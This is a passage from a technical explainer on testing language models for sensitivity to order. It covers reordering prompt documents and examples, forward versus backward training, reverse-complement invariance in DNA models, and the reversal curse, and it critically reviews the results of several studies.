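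In the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, reordering the evidence passages produced an average flip rate of 41%, before any correction for chance. A flip rate doesn't show whether the model overlooked a document or failed to combine two it had found. To find out, the tester can keep the order fixed and ask about each fact separately ("Who directed the film?" and "Where is Ana Ruiz from?"). If the model answers both correctly but fails the combined question, it has trouble combining the facts.

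The order of the two relevant documents and the distance between them may both affect the model's answer, so the tester should vary them separately. With ten documents of similar length, the two relevant ones could be in positions 5 and 6, 3 and 8, or 1 and 10, in either order. Their average distance to the question is about the same in all six arrangements, so it can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

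When a model cites documents by number, a permutation test should check both the facts in its answer and the citations. Reordering the documents should leave the facts unchanged (invariance) and change the citations to match the new order (equivariance). If the film document moves from first to fourth place and the documents are renumbered by position, a citation of document 1 should become a citation of document 4. A model that still cites document 1 is citing the wrong document, even if its answer is correct.

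The expected answer is harder to define when documents disagree. If two undated reports put the cost of a bridge at $40 million and $60 million, their order is no reason to prefer either figure. A good answer mentions both, and a model that repeats whichever figure comes last fails the test. But if the documents are successive drafts of a contract, with the oldest first, the last one is the right source.

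### Worked examples in a prompt

A worked example is an input together with its correct output, such as a film review labelled "positive". Putting a few of these before the real question often improves a model's answers without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Tests of example order go back to *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, in which Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in all 24 orders and measured how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classified other reviews. Accuracy was more than 85% with some orders and about 50%, the chance level, with others.

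An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next largest. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. Across orders, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

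With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label, so a tester can spot bad orders without knowing the correct labels. Lu and colleagues ranked the orders by how evenly the model's predictions were spread over the labels, using unlabelled text that the model itself had generated. Choosing the orders with the most even predictions improved accuracy by 13% on average, relative to its starting level. The method makes most sense when the true labels are about equally common.

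#### Reordering examples or replacing them

*Order Matters* compares the effect of reordering examples with that of choosing different ones. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of examples. They sorted the examples in each set by fixed rules, then applied the same ten permutations to every set so that orders were comparable across sets. They measured accuracy on 500 questions for all 100 combinations.

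Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points across orders of the same set of examples and 2.25 points across different sets in the same order. The gap was larger for Gemma-3-27B (1.6 and 2.6 points), while for GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 and 2.0 points). Chance is unlikely to explain spreads of this size. A model would have to answer about 400 of the same 500 questions by independent coin tosses to produce a standard deviation of 2 points.

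The researchers conclude that order matters about as much as the choice of examples. But both figures include the effects of particular combinations, such as a set that works well only in its third order. If accuracy depended only on these combinations, the two figures would be equal, even though no set or order was better in general. If no permutation had a general advantage, the general differences between sets would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points (the square root of 2.25² − 1.97²), and particular combinations would account for the rest. It would then be better to compare complete prompts than to choose the examples first and their order afterwards.

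#### What happens with more examples

The prompts in *Order Matters* contained 8 to 28 examples. Order affected classification more than mathematics, with spreads of 1.7 to 2.7 points for classification and 1.4 to 1.7 points for mathematics. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used up to 128 examples and found the opposite. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of the same examples. As they added examples, the standard deviation fell on classification tasks, as earlier studies had found, but rose on reasoning tasks, where each example included a written solution.

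They repeated the reasoning tests with newly drawn examples. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, for examples with the solutions supplied by the dataset:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | Most examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |
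| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |

Chung and colleagues say the same trends persist, but for Qwen3-14B the spread didn't grow. Five orders are also too few to measure a spread precisely. If the standard deviation across five orders is 1 point, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 points. So it is fairly clear that more examples don't make order irrelevant on reasoning tasks, but much less clear that they make it matter more. Testing twenty orders, with a same-order control, would give a firmer answer.

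### Why the order of independent examples shouldn't matter

Observations are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are always exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why a Bayesian learner who treats the examples as such draws ignores their order. The learner doesn't know the source, so it averages over the possible sources θ, weighted by their prior probability π(θ):

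p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the examples. Their order can't affect the result, because a product is the same whatever the order of its factors.

For instance, suppose a learner tosses a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. With two heads and one tail, this is 3/5, whether the tail came first, second or last.

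#### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues didn't test reordering directly. They tested the martingale property, which every learner that treats its data as exchangeable must satisfy:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

In words, the learner's prediction for the next observation must equal its prediction for any later one, given the same data. The coin learner satisfies this condition. It assigns heads a probability of 3/5 on the next toss. If that toss is heads, the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 3/6. Averaged over both outcomes, the probability of heads on the following toss is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as for the next toss.

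The property can be checked in a language model in four steps:

1. Give the model some observations and record its prediction for the next one.
2. Have the model generate more observations itself, add them to the prompt, and record its new prediction.
3. Repeat the second step many times from the same starting point and average the new predictions.
4. Compare the average with the first prediction.

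The generated observations contain no new information about the source, so the average should not change. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three kinds of synthetic data from sources they knew. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as it would in a Bayesian learner. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

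Suppose a company running a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model doesn't treat the patients as exchangeable, its forecast can depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though the order of the patients carries no information.

A model can pass the martingale test and still be sensitive to order, although failing the test does show that it isn't treating the data as exchangeable. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability of heads and moves its prediction halfway towards each result it sees. Its prediction becomes 75% after heads and 25% after tails, which average to the original 50%. At every later step, its expected next prediction also equals its current one, so it passes. But its probability of heads is 37.5% after heads then tails, and 62.5% after tails then heads. The martingale test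 therefore can't replace a permutation test, which would detect this difference.

### When the order of examples carries information

The argument from exchangeability assumes that the learner knows the examples are independent draws. Prompts rarely state this, and in ordinary text order usually carries information. If four examples are labelled positive, negative, positive, negative, a sensible reader might suspect an alternating pattern and expect "positive" next, and a Bayesian learner that allows for such patterns would also react to the order. As with ranked lists, a tester can count that reaction as an error only if the prompt states that the order is random.

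Sometimes the order of the examples is evidence. If a shop's daily sales rise over a week, the same seven figures in reverse support a different forecast. Order also matters for labelled messages if the labelling rules changed halfway through. An invariance test is wrong for such data unless each example includes its date.

Order matters in a textbook, which moves gradually from one idea to the next to help students learn. Chung and colleagues suggest ordering the worked solutions in a prompt the same way. They represented each example as a point in an embedding space and measured how sharply the path through the examples turned. Across random orders of 128 examples, accuracy tended to be higher when the path was smoother, with a correlation of about 0.55.

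A correlation alone wouldn't show that smoothness helps, so they also built two orders from the same examples. Both kept similar examples close together, but one had gentle turns and the other sharp ones. With GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B on number theory and geometry, the smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. It beat the examples' original order less consistently, doing better in 18 of 24 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in one. Those 24 also covered questions about detective stories.

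A curriculum doesn't change the expected answer to the test question, so an invariance test is still valid. For example, a triangle has the same area whether the easier examples come first or last. The test isn't valid for the sales figures, because their order changes which forecast is right. Developers have good reason to use a helpful order, but they should also report the model's accuracy with random orders, since users are unlikely to arrange their own examples as carefully.

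## Reversal tests on whole sequences: text and DNA

Reversing the words of "Sean is hurting Ethan" gives "Ethan hurting is Sean", which is not a sentence. A model should give the reversed version a low probability, so a tester can't expect a single model to score both versions the same. The fair test for text compares two models. One learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The other trains on the same texts with the tokens reversed, so it learns to predict each token from the tokens after it. Both then score the same text, and the tester checks whether they give it the same probability. With DNA, a suitable reversal can leave the correct answer unchanged, so the tester needs only one model.

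### An ideal model gives the same probability in both directions

Suppose a language has only four texts, each two tokens long:

| Text | Probability | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.6 × 2/3 |
| hot milk | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.4 × 1/4 |
| cold tea | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.6 × 1/3 |
| cold milk | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.4 × 3/4 |

An ideal forward model gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, because half of all texts start with it, and then gives "tea" a probability of 0.8, because 80% of the texts that start with "hot" continue with "tea". The product is 0.4. An ideal backward model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, because 60% of texts end with it, and then gives "hot" a probability of 2/3, so the product is again 0.4.

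The same holds for longer texts, because the probability of a token given some others is the probability of all of them together divided by the probability of the others. For three tokens a, b and c:

Forwards: P(a) × P(a, b)/P(a) × P(a, b, c)/P(a, b) = P(a, b, c)

Backwards: P(c) × P(b, c)/P(c) × P(a, b, c)/P(b, c) = P(a, b, c)

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so only the probability of the whole text remains. This is the chain rule of probability. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for texts of any length and any fixed order of the tokens, including a random one.

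The forward and backward models' total losses on a text have to match, but their losses on individual tokens can differ. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. For "hot tea", the losses are 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916 forwards and 0.511 + 0.405 = 0.916 backwards. For the totals to match, both models have to score every token, including the first one they read, which requires a marker in front of it. Without the marker, the forward model would skip "hot" and give the text a probability of 0.8, while the backward model would skip "tea" and give it a probability of 0.67. Luo and colleagues found this mistake in several earlier studies.

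The theorem is about two ways of scoring the same text. It doesn't imply that "tea hot", which never occurs in this language, is as probable as "hot tea". Sahasrabudhe describes a separate measure, the time-reversal divergence, which is zero only if every text is exactly as probable as its reversal.

### Trained models do slightly worse backwards

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of GPT-2-style models from scratch on web text. The two models in a pair had the same architecture and settings and saw the same pieces of text in the same order. They differed only in the direction of the tokens. The table shows the forward model's loss per token and how far the backward model's loss was above or below it, for windows of 256 tokens:

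| Parameters | English, forwards | English, backwards | French, forwards | French, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 4.064 | +0.10% | 3.964 | +0.63% |
| 22 million | 3.799 | +0.11% | 3.683 | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
| 162 million | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 million | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

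The backward model did worse in every pair except the smallest English one, and the gap grew with model size. For the largest French pair, perplexity was about 17.5 backward and 16.2 forward. Size still mattered more than direction, since the largest backward model in each language beat the second-largest forward model.

The gap had the same sign in nine other languages: German, Turkish, Finnish, Vietnamese, Greek, Indonesian, Tagalog, Arabic and Hebrew. In Vietnamese it rose from 1.67% for a model with 405 million parameters to 2.81% for one with 1.6 billion. It also grew in English and French as the researchers lengthened the window from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that the gap depends on links between distant parts of a text.

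Chance and the tokenizer are unlikely to explain the forward model's advantage. Four Greek runs with different random starting weights gave a gap of 2.46%, plus or minus 0.18. The main experiments used a tokenizer fitted to forward text for both directions, which could have favoured the forward model. But the forward model still did better when Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted a new tokenizer to reversed French and Greek text.

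Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, extended the comparison to models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens. The backward models again learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. By the chain rule, an ideal model's average uncertainty per token is the same in both directions, and Yin, Cheng and colleagues say that both models have the same optimum. Their explanation for the gap, that the text before a token is on average more informative about it than the text after it, therefore can't be right for the true probabilities.

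The 7-billion-parameter backward model also did much worse on some benchmarks, such as trivia questions (39.1% against 57.3%) and school maths (1.7% against 16.8%). The chain rule doesn't predict how well a model answers questions, so these scores don't test it. The format probably also put the backward model at a disadvantage. It read the reversed question and then produced the reversed answer, so in normal reading order the answer came before the question, which is rare in ordinary text.

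Training from scratch matters for a fair comparison. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that continued the training of an existing forward model. The loss on reversed text fell quickly but stayed above the loss on forward text. The model's earlier training on forward text could explain that result by itself.

### Why predicting backwards might be harder

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. To demonstrate this, they trained models on strings that contain two prime numbers followed by their product. An ideal model would have a total loss of 17.64 per string in either direction. The forward model, which had to multiply the primes, had a loss of 22.2, while the backward model, which had to factor the product, had a loss of about 30. The backward model extracted less than one bit about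 the larger prime from the product.

Text rarely requires factoring, so they also propose a more general explanation based on sparsity, meaning that each part of a sequence depends on only a few others. Suppose a string has four random bits, x₁ to x₄, followed by four more, y₁ to y₄. The bit y₁ copies x₁, and each later y is 1 if the x in the same place differs from the x before it, and 0 otherwise. A forward model needs at most two earlier bits to predict each y. A backward model reads the y's first and then has to predict x₄, which is 1 if an odd number of the y's are 1, so it needs all four. With twenty x's and twenty y's, it would need all twenty y's.

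This shows how a gap could arise, but not why forwards should be the easier direction in human languages. Papadopoulos and colleagues conjecture that people can only pass on changes to a language that are simple for someone who hears it forwards, and that such changes usually look more complicated in reverse. They tested this on artificial bit strings, but not on natural languages. After small changes to the rule that links the two halves, the forward model had a lower loss than the backward one in all three comparisons, but each difference was smaller than the two margins of error combined.

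### Other fixed orders

Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles, using three sizes, three token orders and three sets of random starting weights. The orders were forwards, backwards and one fixed random permutation of each window of 1,024 tokens. They compared perplexities on 9,413 other texts and expressed each average difference in standard deviations of the difference between texts:

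| Parameters | Forwards and backwards | Forwards and permuted | Two forward models with different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 2.15 | 0.14 |

Forward models had the lowest perplexity and permuted models had by far the highest. Among the smallest models, the perplexity gap between forward and reversed models was no larger than the gap between two forward models with different starting weights, so comparing just one model per direction would have given little evidence about the effect of direction. Among the largest models, direction clearly affected perplexity more than the starting weights did.

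The large gap for permuted text makes sense because a reversal keeps neighbouring tokens together, while a random permutation scatters them across the window. Luo and colleagues found that forward and backward models both attended strongly to nearby and very distant tokens, whereas the permuted models spread their attention more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers. They attribute the perplexity gaps to these position biases. But the scattered text could also have caused the attention patterns, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the patterns would shrink the gaps.

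They also criticise *Arrows of Time* on two points, neither of which undermines its main result. First, they object that a tokenizer fitted to reversed text produces different tokens, so the two models no longer score the same sequence. But *Arrows of Time* used such a tokenizer only in the additional check on French and Greek, and used it for both the forward and backward models, so both still scored the same tokens. Second, they object that the experiment with prime numbers reverses the logic of the task instead of the tokens. However, *Arrows of Time* reports that both models read the same strings, one from the first token and the other from the last.

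Careless set-ups can still create false differences. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), an earlier study of the same neuroscience texts, found that backward models agreed less with human experts than forward models did about which questions were hard. After Luo and colleagues added the missing start marker and used one tokenizer for both directions, the correlations with the experts were 0.12 forwards and 0.10 backwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Forward and backward models also did about equally well at telling real abstracts from altered ones, so a small gap in perplexity need not affect a model's usefulness.

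### Do the theorem and the measurements conflict?

The theorem describes exact probabilities, and the experiments describe networks that only approximate them. The expected loss has two parts:

loss = H(P) + D(P, P_model)

H(P), the entropy, is the loss of an ideal model, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The chain rule makes H the same in both directions, so the whole difference in loss comes from D. In the largest French pair, the backward model was therefore further from the true probabilities by 0.074 per token. The experiment doesn't show how far the forward model was from the true probabilities, because nobody knows H for French. Equal losses wouldn't show that both models were right, since they could be equally far off.

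Sahasrabudhe's claim does conflict with the measurements. He argues, without experiments, that training can't distinguish a collection of texts from its reversal, and predicts that matched models will have indistinguishable learning curves. His proof sketch reverses both the tokens and the causal mask, which only changes the order in which the computer stores the tokens, so it compares a forward model with itself. The network still predicts "hot" first and then "tea" from "hot", which gives 0.5 × 0.8. A real backward model keeps the ordinary mask and predicts "tea" first and then "hot" from "tea", which gives 0.6 × 2/3.

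| Claim | Concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixed order gives a text the same probability | Ideal model | Proven |
| The lowest possible loss is the same in both directions | Ideal model | Follows from the first claim |
| Backward models end with a slightly higher loss | Trained networks | Measured repeatedly |
| Forward and backward learning curves are the same | Trained networks | Contradicted by the measurements |

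Reversal tests on whole sequences don't show whether a forward model can use a fact in both directions. The reversal curse is a separate problem, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer the question that starts from B.

### The reverse complement of a DNA sequence

A DNA molecule has two strands. Each A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and each C with a G. The strands run in opposite directions, and biologists write each one in its own direction. To get from AACG to the sequence of the other strand:

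1. Replace each letter with its partner, which gives TTGC.
2. Reverse the result, which gives CGTT.

The reverse complement of AACG is CGTT. Complementing CGTT gives GCAA, and reversing GCAA gives AACG, so taking the reverse complement twice restores the original sequence, as reversing twice does.

AACG and CGTT describe the same piece of DNA, so any label that belongs to the piece as a whole should be invariant. An example is whether it contains a promoter, a region where the cell starts copying a gene. A profile, which has a value for each place along the sequence, should be equivariant. Suppose the values for AACG are 1, 5, 2 and 0. The last letter of AACG pairs with the first letter of CGTT, so the profile for CGTT should be 0, 2, 5 and 1. If the profile has a separate track for each strand, the tracks should also change places:

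| | Strand as written | Opposite strand |
|---|---|---|
| AACG | 1, 5, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 4 |
| CGTT | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 5, 1 |

Reversing the letters without exchanging them gives GCAA, which is generally a different molecule. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) uses this plain reversal and assumes that the label stays the same because the sequence contains the same letters. This is doubtful, because many promoters, for example, contain the signal TATAAA. Its reverse complement, TTTATA, is the same signal seen from the other strand, but its plain reversal, AAATAT, is not.

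Some labels depend on the strand. The clearest case is a task that asks which strand a gene is on, and DNA replication and some chemical modifications of DNA also treat the strands differently. The wording of the task can matter too. "Is there a splice site on either strand?" should get the same answer for both sequences, but "Is there one on the strand as written?" need not. (At splice sites, the cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene.)

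### Flips in three DNA models

Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, tested NT-v2, which uses six-letter tokens; DNABERT-2, which uses tokens of varying length; and HyenaDNA, a non-transformer model that uses single-letter tokens. Ma fine-tuned each model on 18 classification tasks and measured how often the predicted class changed when a sequence was replaced with its reverse complement.

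A model might give a DNA sequence a 70% probability of being a promoter when it reads AACG but 40% when it reads the reverse complement, CGTT, so its answer flips from yes to no. There are three common ways to reduce such flips.

- Data augmentation replaces each training sequence with its reverse complement half of the time and keeps the label. The model sees both versions, but training never compares its two answers.
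- Test-time averaging runs the finished model on both sequences and averages the results. The answer is then 55% for either sequence, so it can't flip, but each prediction takes two runs.
- Ma's penalty adds the disagreement between the two answers to the training loss.

With the penalty, the loss becomes

task loss + λ · D(f(x), Πf(RC(x)))

Here RC(x) is the reverse complement, and Π puts the second answer into the same form as the first, for example by reversing a profile. λ sets the weight of the penalty. For classification, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence added up in both directions. In the example, it is 0.3 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.38. (Ma also softens the probabilities first.)

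The table shows the average flip rates in percent, first with the penalty and then with augmentation. Histone marks are chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around, and enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity.

| Tasks | NT-v2 | HyenaDNA | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histone marks | 15.6 / 15.4 | 12.5 / 11.3 | 14.5 / 11.9 |
| Splice sites | 2.4 / 4.3 | 11.4 / 10.8 | 8.0 / 10.1 |
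| Enhancers | 10.6 / 12.0 | 10.8 / 11.9 | 14.7 / 14.3 |
| Promoters | 7.3 / 7.6 | 7.4 / 8.7 | 7.9 / 7.0 |

The penalty produced fewer flips than augmentation in only 6 of the 12 averages and 33 of the 54 combinations of model and task, which doesn't support Ma's claim that it did so consistently. Its advantage in accuracy was clearer. It scored higher than augmentation in 48 of the 54 combinations on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The penalty may have had a small advantage because Ma chose λ separately for each task, while augmentation had no such setting. All final runs used a single random seed.

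A model can have a low flip rate and still predict poorly. When DNABERT-2 was trained with the penalty on a histone task, it flipped its prediction on only 3.1% of sequences, its lowest rate on any task. But its Matthews coefficient was 0.17, compared with 0.52 when it was trained with augmentation.

The penalty had a higher average Matthews coefficient than test-time averaging in 11 of 12 cases, all except HyenaDNA on splice sites. On another measure of accuracy, the 0.884 reported for averaging in that case, against 0.718 for the penalty, is suspect. The paper gives averaging exactly the same score, 0.9967, for all three models on one of the three splice-site tasks, which looks like a copying error. Ma also applied averaging only to models trained without augmentation or the penalty. Averaging can follow either kind of training, so the most useful comparison would have included those combinations.

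Results for numerical predictions were also mixed. For gene activity, the penalty gave the most accurate predictions for both NT-v2 and HyenaDNA. But the mean squared difference between the two strands' predictions fell only for HyenaDNA, from 0.079 to 0.042, and rose from 0.044 to 0.054 for NT-v2. On a profile task, where Π reverses the order of the values, Ma reports that the penalty gave both models their lowest errors.

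#### A control in which the answer should change

Ma also had the models classify promoters as coming from the plus or the minus strand. Taking the reverse complement always changes the correct answer, so a perfect model would have a flip rate of 100%.

| Model | Flip rate: ordinary training → penalty | Matthews coefficient: ordinary training → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NT-v2 | 62.7% → 27.4% | 0.63 → 0.61 |
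| HyenaDNA | 84.6% → 75.4% | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| DNABERT-2 | 80.9% → 49.4% | 0.47 → 0.39 |

The penalty reduced the flips, as intended, but made all three models less accurate. Under the general equation, this task is equivariant, with a ρ that exchanges "plus" and "minus", although Ma describes it as lacking the symmetry. If Π made the same exchange, the penalty would reward the correct behaviour.

### Models with the symmetry built in

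A model's architecture can also guarantee the symmetry for any weights, as RoPE does for shift invariance. Schiff, Kao and colleagues (2024) built such a model, *Caduceus*, for long DNA sequences. They extended Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence step by step without attention, to read in both directions and to be equivariant under the reverse complement. They report that on a difficult task, predicting the effects of genetic variants, Caduceus beat models ten times its size that lacked one or both of these features, though that comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the symmetry.

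Ma objects that developers can't add such designs to existing, widely used models, and that the designs don't suit tasks in which the strand matters. The first objection is a real limitation, but the second depends on the model's output. An equivariant model with one output for each strand could still tell the strands apart if taking the reverse complement of the input swaps the two outputs.

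## Reversal tests on relations: from "A is B" to "B is A"

A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* should be able to answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" Many models can't, though they can often answer a question that starts from the director's name. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name.

In a permutation test, both versions of the input are prompts. In a reversal test, the model is trained on "A is B" and then questioned in the other direction, with a prompt that doesn't contain the fact. The test therefore measures what the model has learned and can recall rather than how it reads a prompt.

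### Valid and invalid reversals

"B is A" is shorthand for a more general form, which Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) give in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. If training presents the fact A R B, where R is a relation, the test question has to start from B, use the inverse relation R⁻¹ and have A as its answer.

| Fact in training | Question that starts from B | Is it a fair test? |
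|---|---|---|
| Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*? | Yes |
| Alice is married to Bob | Who is Bob married to? | Yes |
| Tom's mother is Mary | Who is Mary's son? | Only if the tester accepts Mary's other sons |
| Lyon is in France | Which city is in France? | No, because there are too many right answers |
| Every dog is an animal | Is every animal a dog? | Only as a control, because the right answer is no |

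*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description in Berglund and colleagues' data fits exactly one person, so each reverse question has a single answer. With real facts, the tester may have to add details until only one answer fits. Asking "Is Tom Mary's son?" avoids multiple answers, but it puts both names in the prompt, so the model no longer has to recall Tom's name when given Mary's.

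The last row is a control that checks whether a model reverses relations it shouldn't. A model that reversed every sentence it learned would pass all the valid tests, but it would also infer from "every dog is an animal" that every animal is a dog. The inverse of "is a type of" is "includes", so the invented fact "gruds are a type of abmes" in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* implies that abmes include gruds, but not that abmes are a type of grud.

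### The experiments of 2023

Berglund and colleagues tested invented facts in five steps:

1. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, and paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts.
2. They made three groups of 30 facts. One group always put the name first, one always put the description first, and one used both orders in separate documents.
3. They wrote each fact in 30 ways without changing its order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.
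4. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all the documents.
5. They asked about the first two groups in both directions, using ten new wordings per fact.

The third group was there to help. It gave the models a chance to learn that facts of this kind can appear in either order. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Order in training | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
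| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Comparisons within a column are the clearest because the questions and the kind of answer stay the same and only the training order differs. Comparisons within a row are also affected by the kind of answer, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without learning enough to answer. To check, the researchers compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. They found no significant difference in any of them, and in 11 of the 12 the random names were on average slightly more probable. Fine-tuning one of the smaller models on 40,000 documents didn't help either.

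A second experiment replaced facts with instructions. Some Llama-1 models learned from instructions that put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and others from instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). In every test, the model received the question and had to produce the answer. Accuracy was above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training.

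The best-known result concerns real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then asked it ten times for a child of each parent, because it might name a sibling, and counted a success if at least one answer was the celebrity. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. (A note in the paper gives 28%, perhaps an average over the ten attempts.)

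These two percentages have different bases. The second covers only pairs whose parent GPT-4 had already named, so its child-to-parent score on those pairs was 100% by construction, and the comparison favours that direction. GPT-4 may also have avoided questions about private people because of its safety training, although Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. A parent's name is also often a poor clue, since many people may share it and few texts mention that particular parent.

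The tests on invented facts show that training on a fact in one direction caused models to learn it in that direction only, because the researchers controlled all the training text about those facts. The celebrity test shows that GPT-4, a widely used model in 2023, had the kind of gaps the reversal curse would produce. It can't show that the curse produced them, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

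#### The same fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put the invented facts directly into GPT-3's prompt, with three worked examples of reversing a fact. Accuracy was 100% in seven of eight combinations of model size and direction, and 96.7% in the eighth. So even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, could reverse a fact in its prompt. This rules out the explanation that the models couldn't understand the questions or produce the names. The task doesn't require much logic, though, since a model can find the matching half of a sentence and copy the other half.

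### Why forward training doesn't teach the reverse

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the failure in a transformer small enough to prove results about. The model learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and then has to name Bob's wife. Its weights determine how strongly each name in a question supports each name as an answer.

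For a single couple there are four such weights: Alice to Bob, Bob to Alice, and each name to itself. The training fact requires a positive weight from Alice to Bob and says nothing about the other three. Many settings would fit, so the result depends on which of them training tends towards. In this model, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards the setting with the lowest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when the weights are small or follow a shared pattern. A simplified calculation, with every required weight set to 1, gives these values:

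| Weights that training requires | Norm if Bob to Alice is 0 | Norm if Bob to Alice is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | 1 | 2 |
| Alice to Bob, Alice to Alice, Bob to Bob | 2.24 | 2 |

With the forward fact alone, the norm is lower when the reverse weight is zero, so the model never stores the reverse. For two or more couples, Ma and colleagues prove that the model gives Bob's wife the same score as every other wife. They describe the reverse weights as zero, but the theorem only requires that these weights don't favour the right woman. The second row is the basis of a remedy described below.

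Jeon and colleagues reach a similar result with a shorter argument. When a left-to-right model learns to predict "Bob" from "Alice", the input doesn't include Bob. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the weights that lead from Bob to other names, so training doesn't change them. If they start at zero, the probability of "Alice" after "Bob" stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, however long training continues.

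The proof by Ma and colleagues relies on several simplifications:

- The model has one layer, and its attention is always split equally between the name and the relation.
- Every name is a single token with a fixed embedding that has nothing in common with any other name's.
- The embedding of "wife" is exactly the negative of the embedding of "husband".
- Everyone has exactly one partner.
- Training has a single best solution and continues long enough to approach it.

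Real models have many layers and split names into tokens that other names share, so the theorem doesn't prove that every left-to-right model must fail. But the simplified model fails even though the third simplification gives it the link between "husband" and "wife" in advance.

### Direction or meaning?

If a model learns "A is the father of B" and can't say who B is the son of, it may not know that "son" is the inverse of "father", or it may be unable to get from B to A. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by varying the relation word and the direction independently. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences about invented families. Most families appeared with both the "father" and the "son" sentence, so the models could learn how the words are related. The 500 test samples left one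 of the two out. After "A is the father of B", there are four possible questions:

| Question | Answer | Relation word | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | Same | Forward |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Inverse | Forward |
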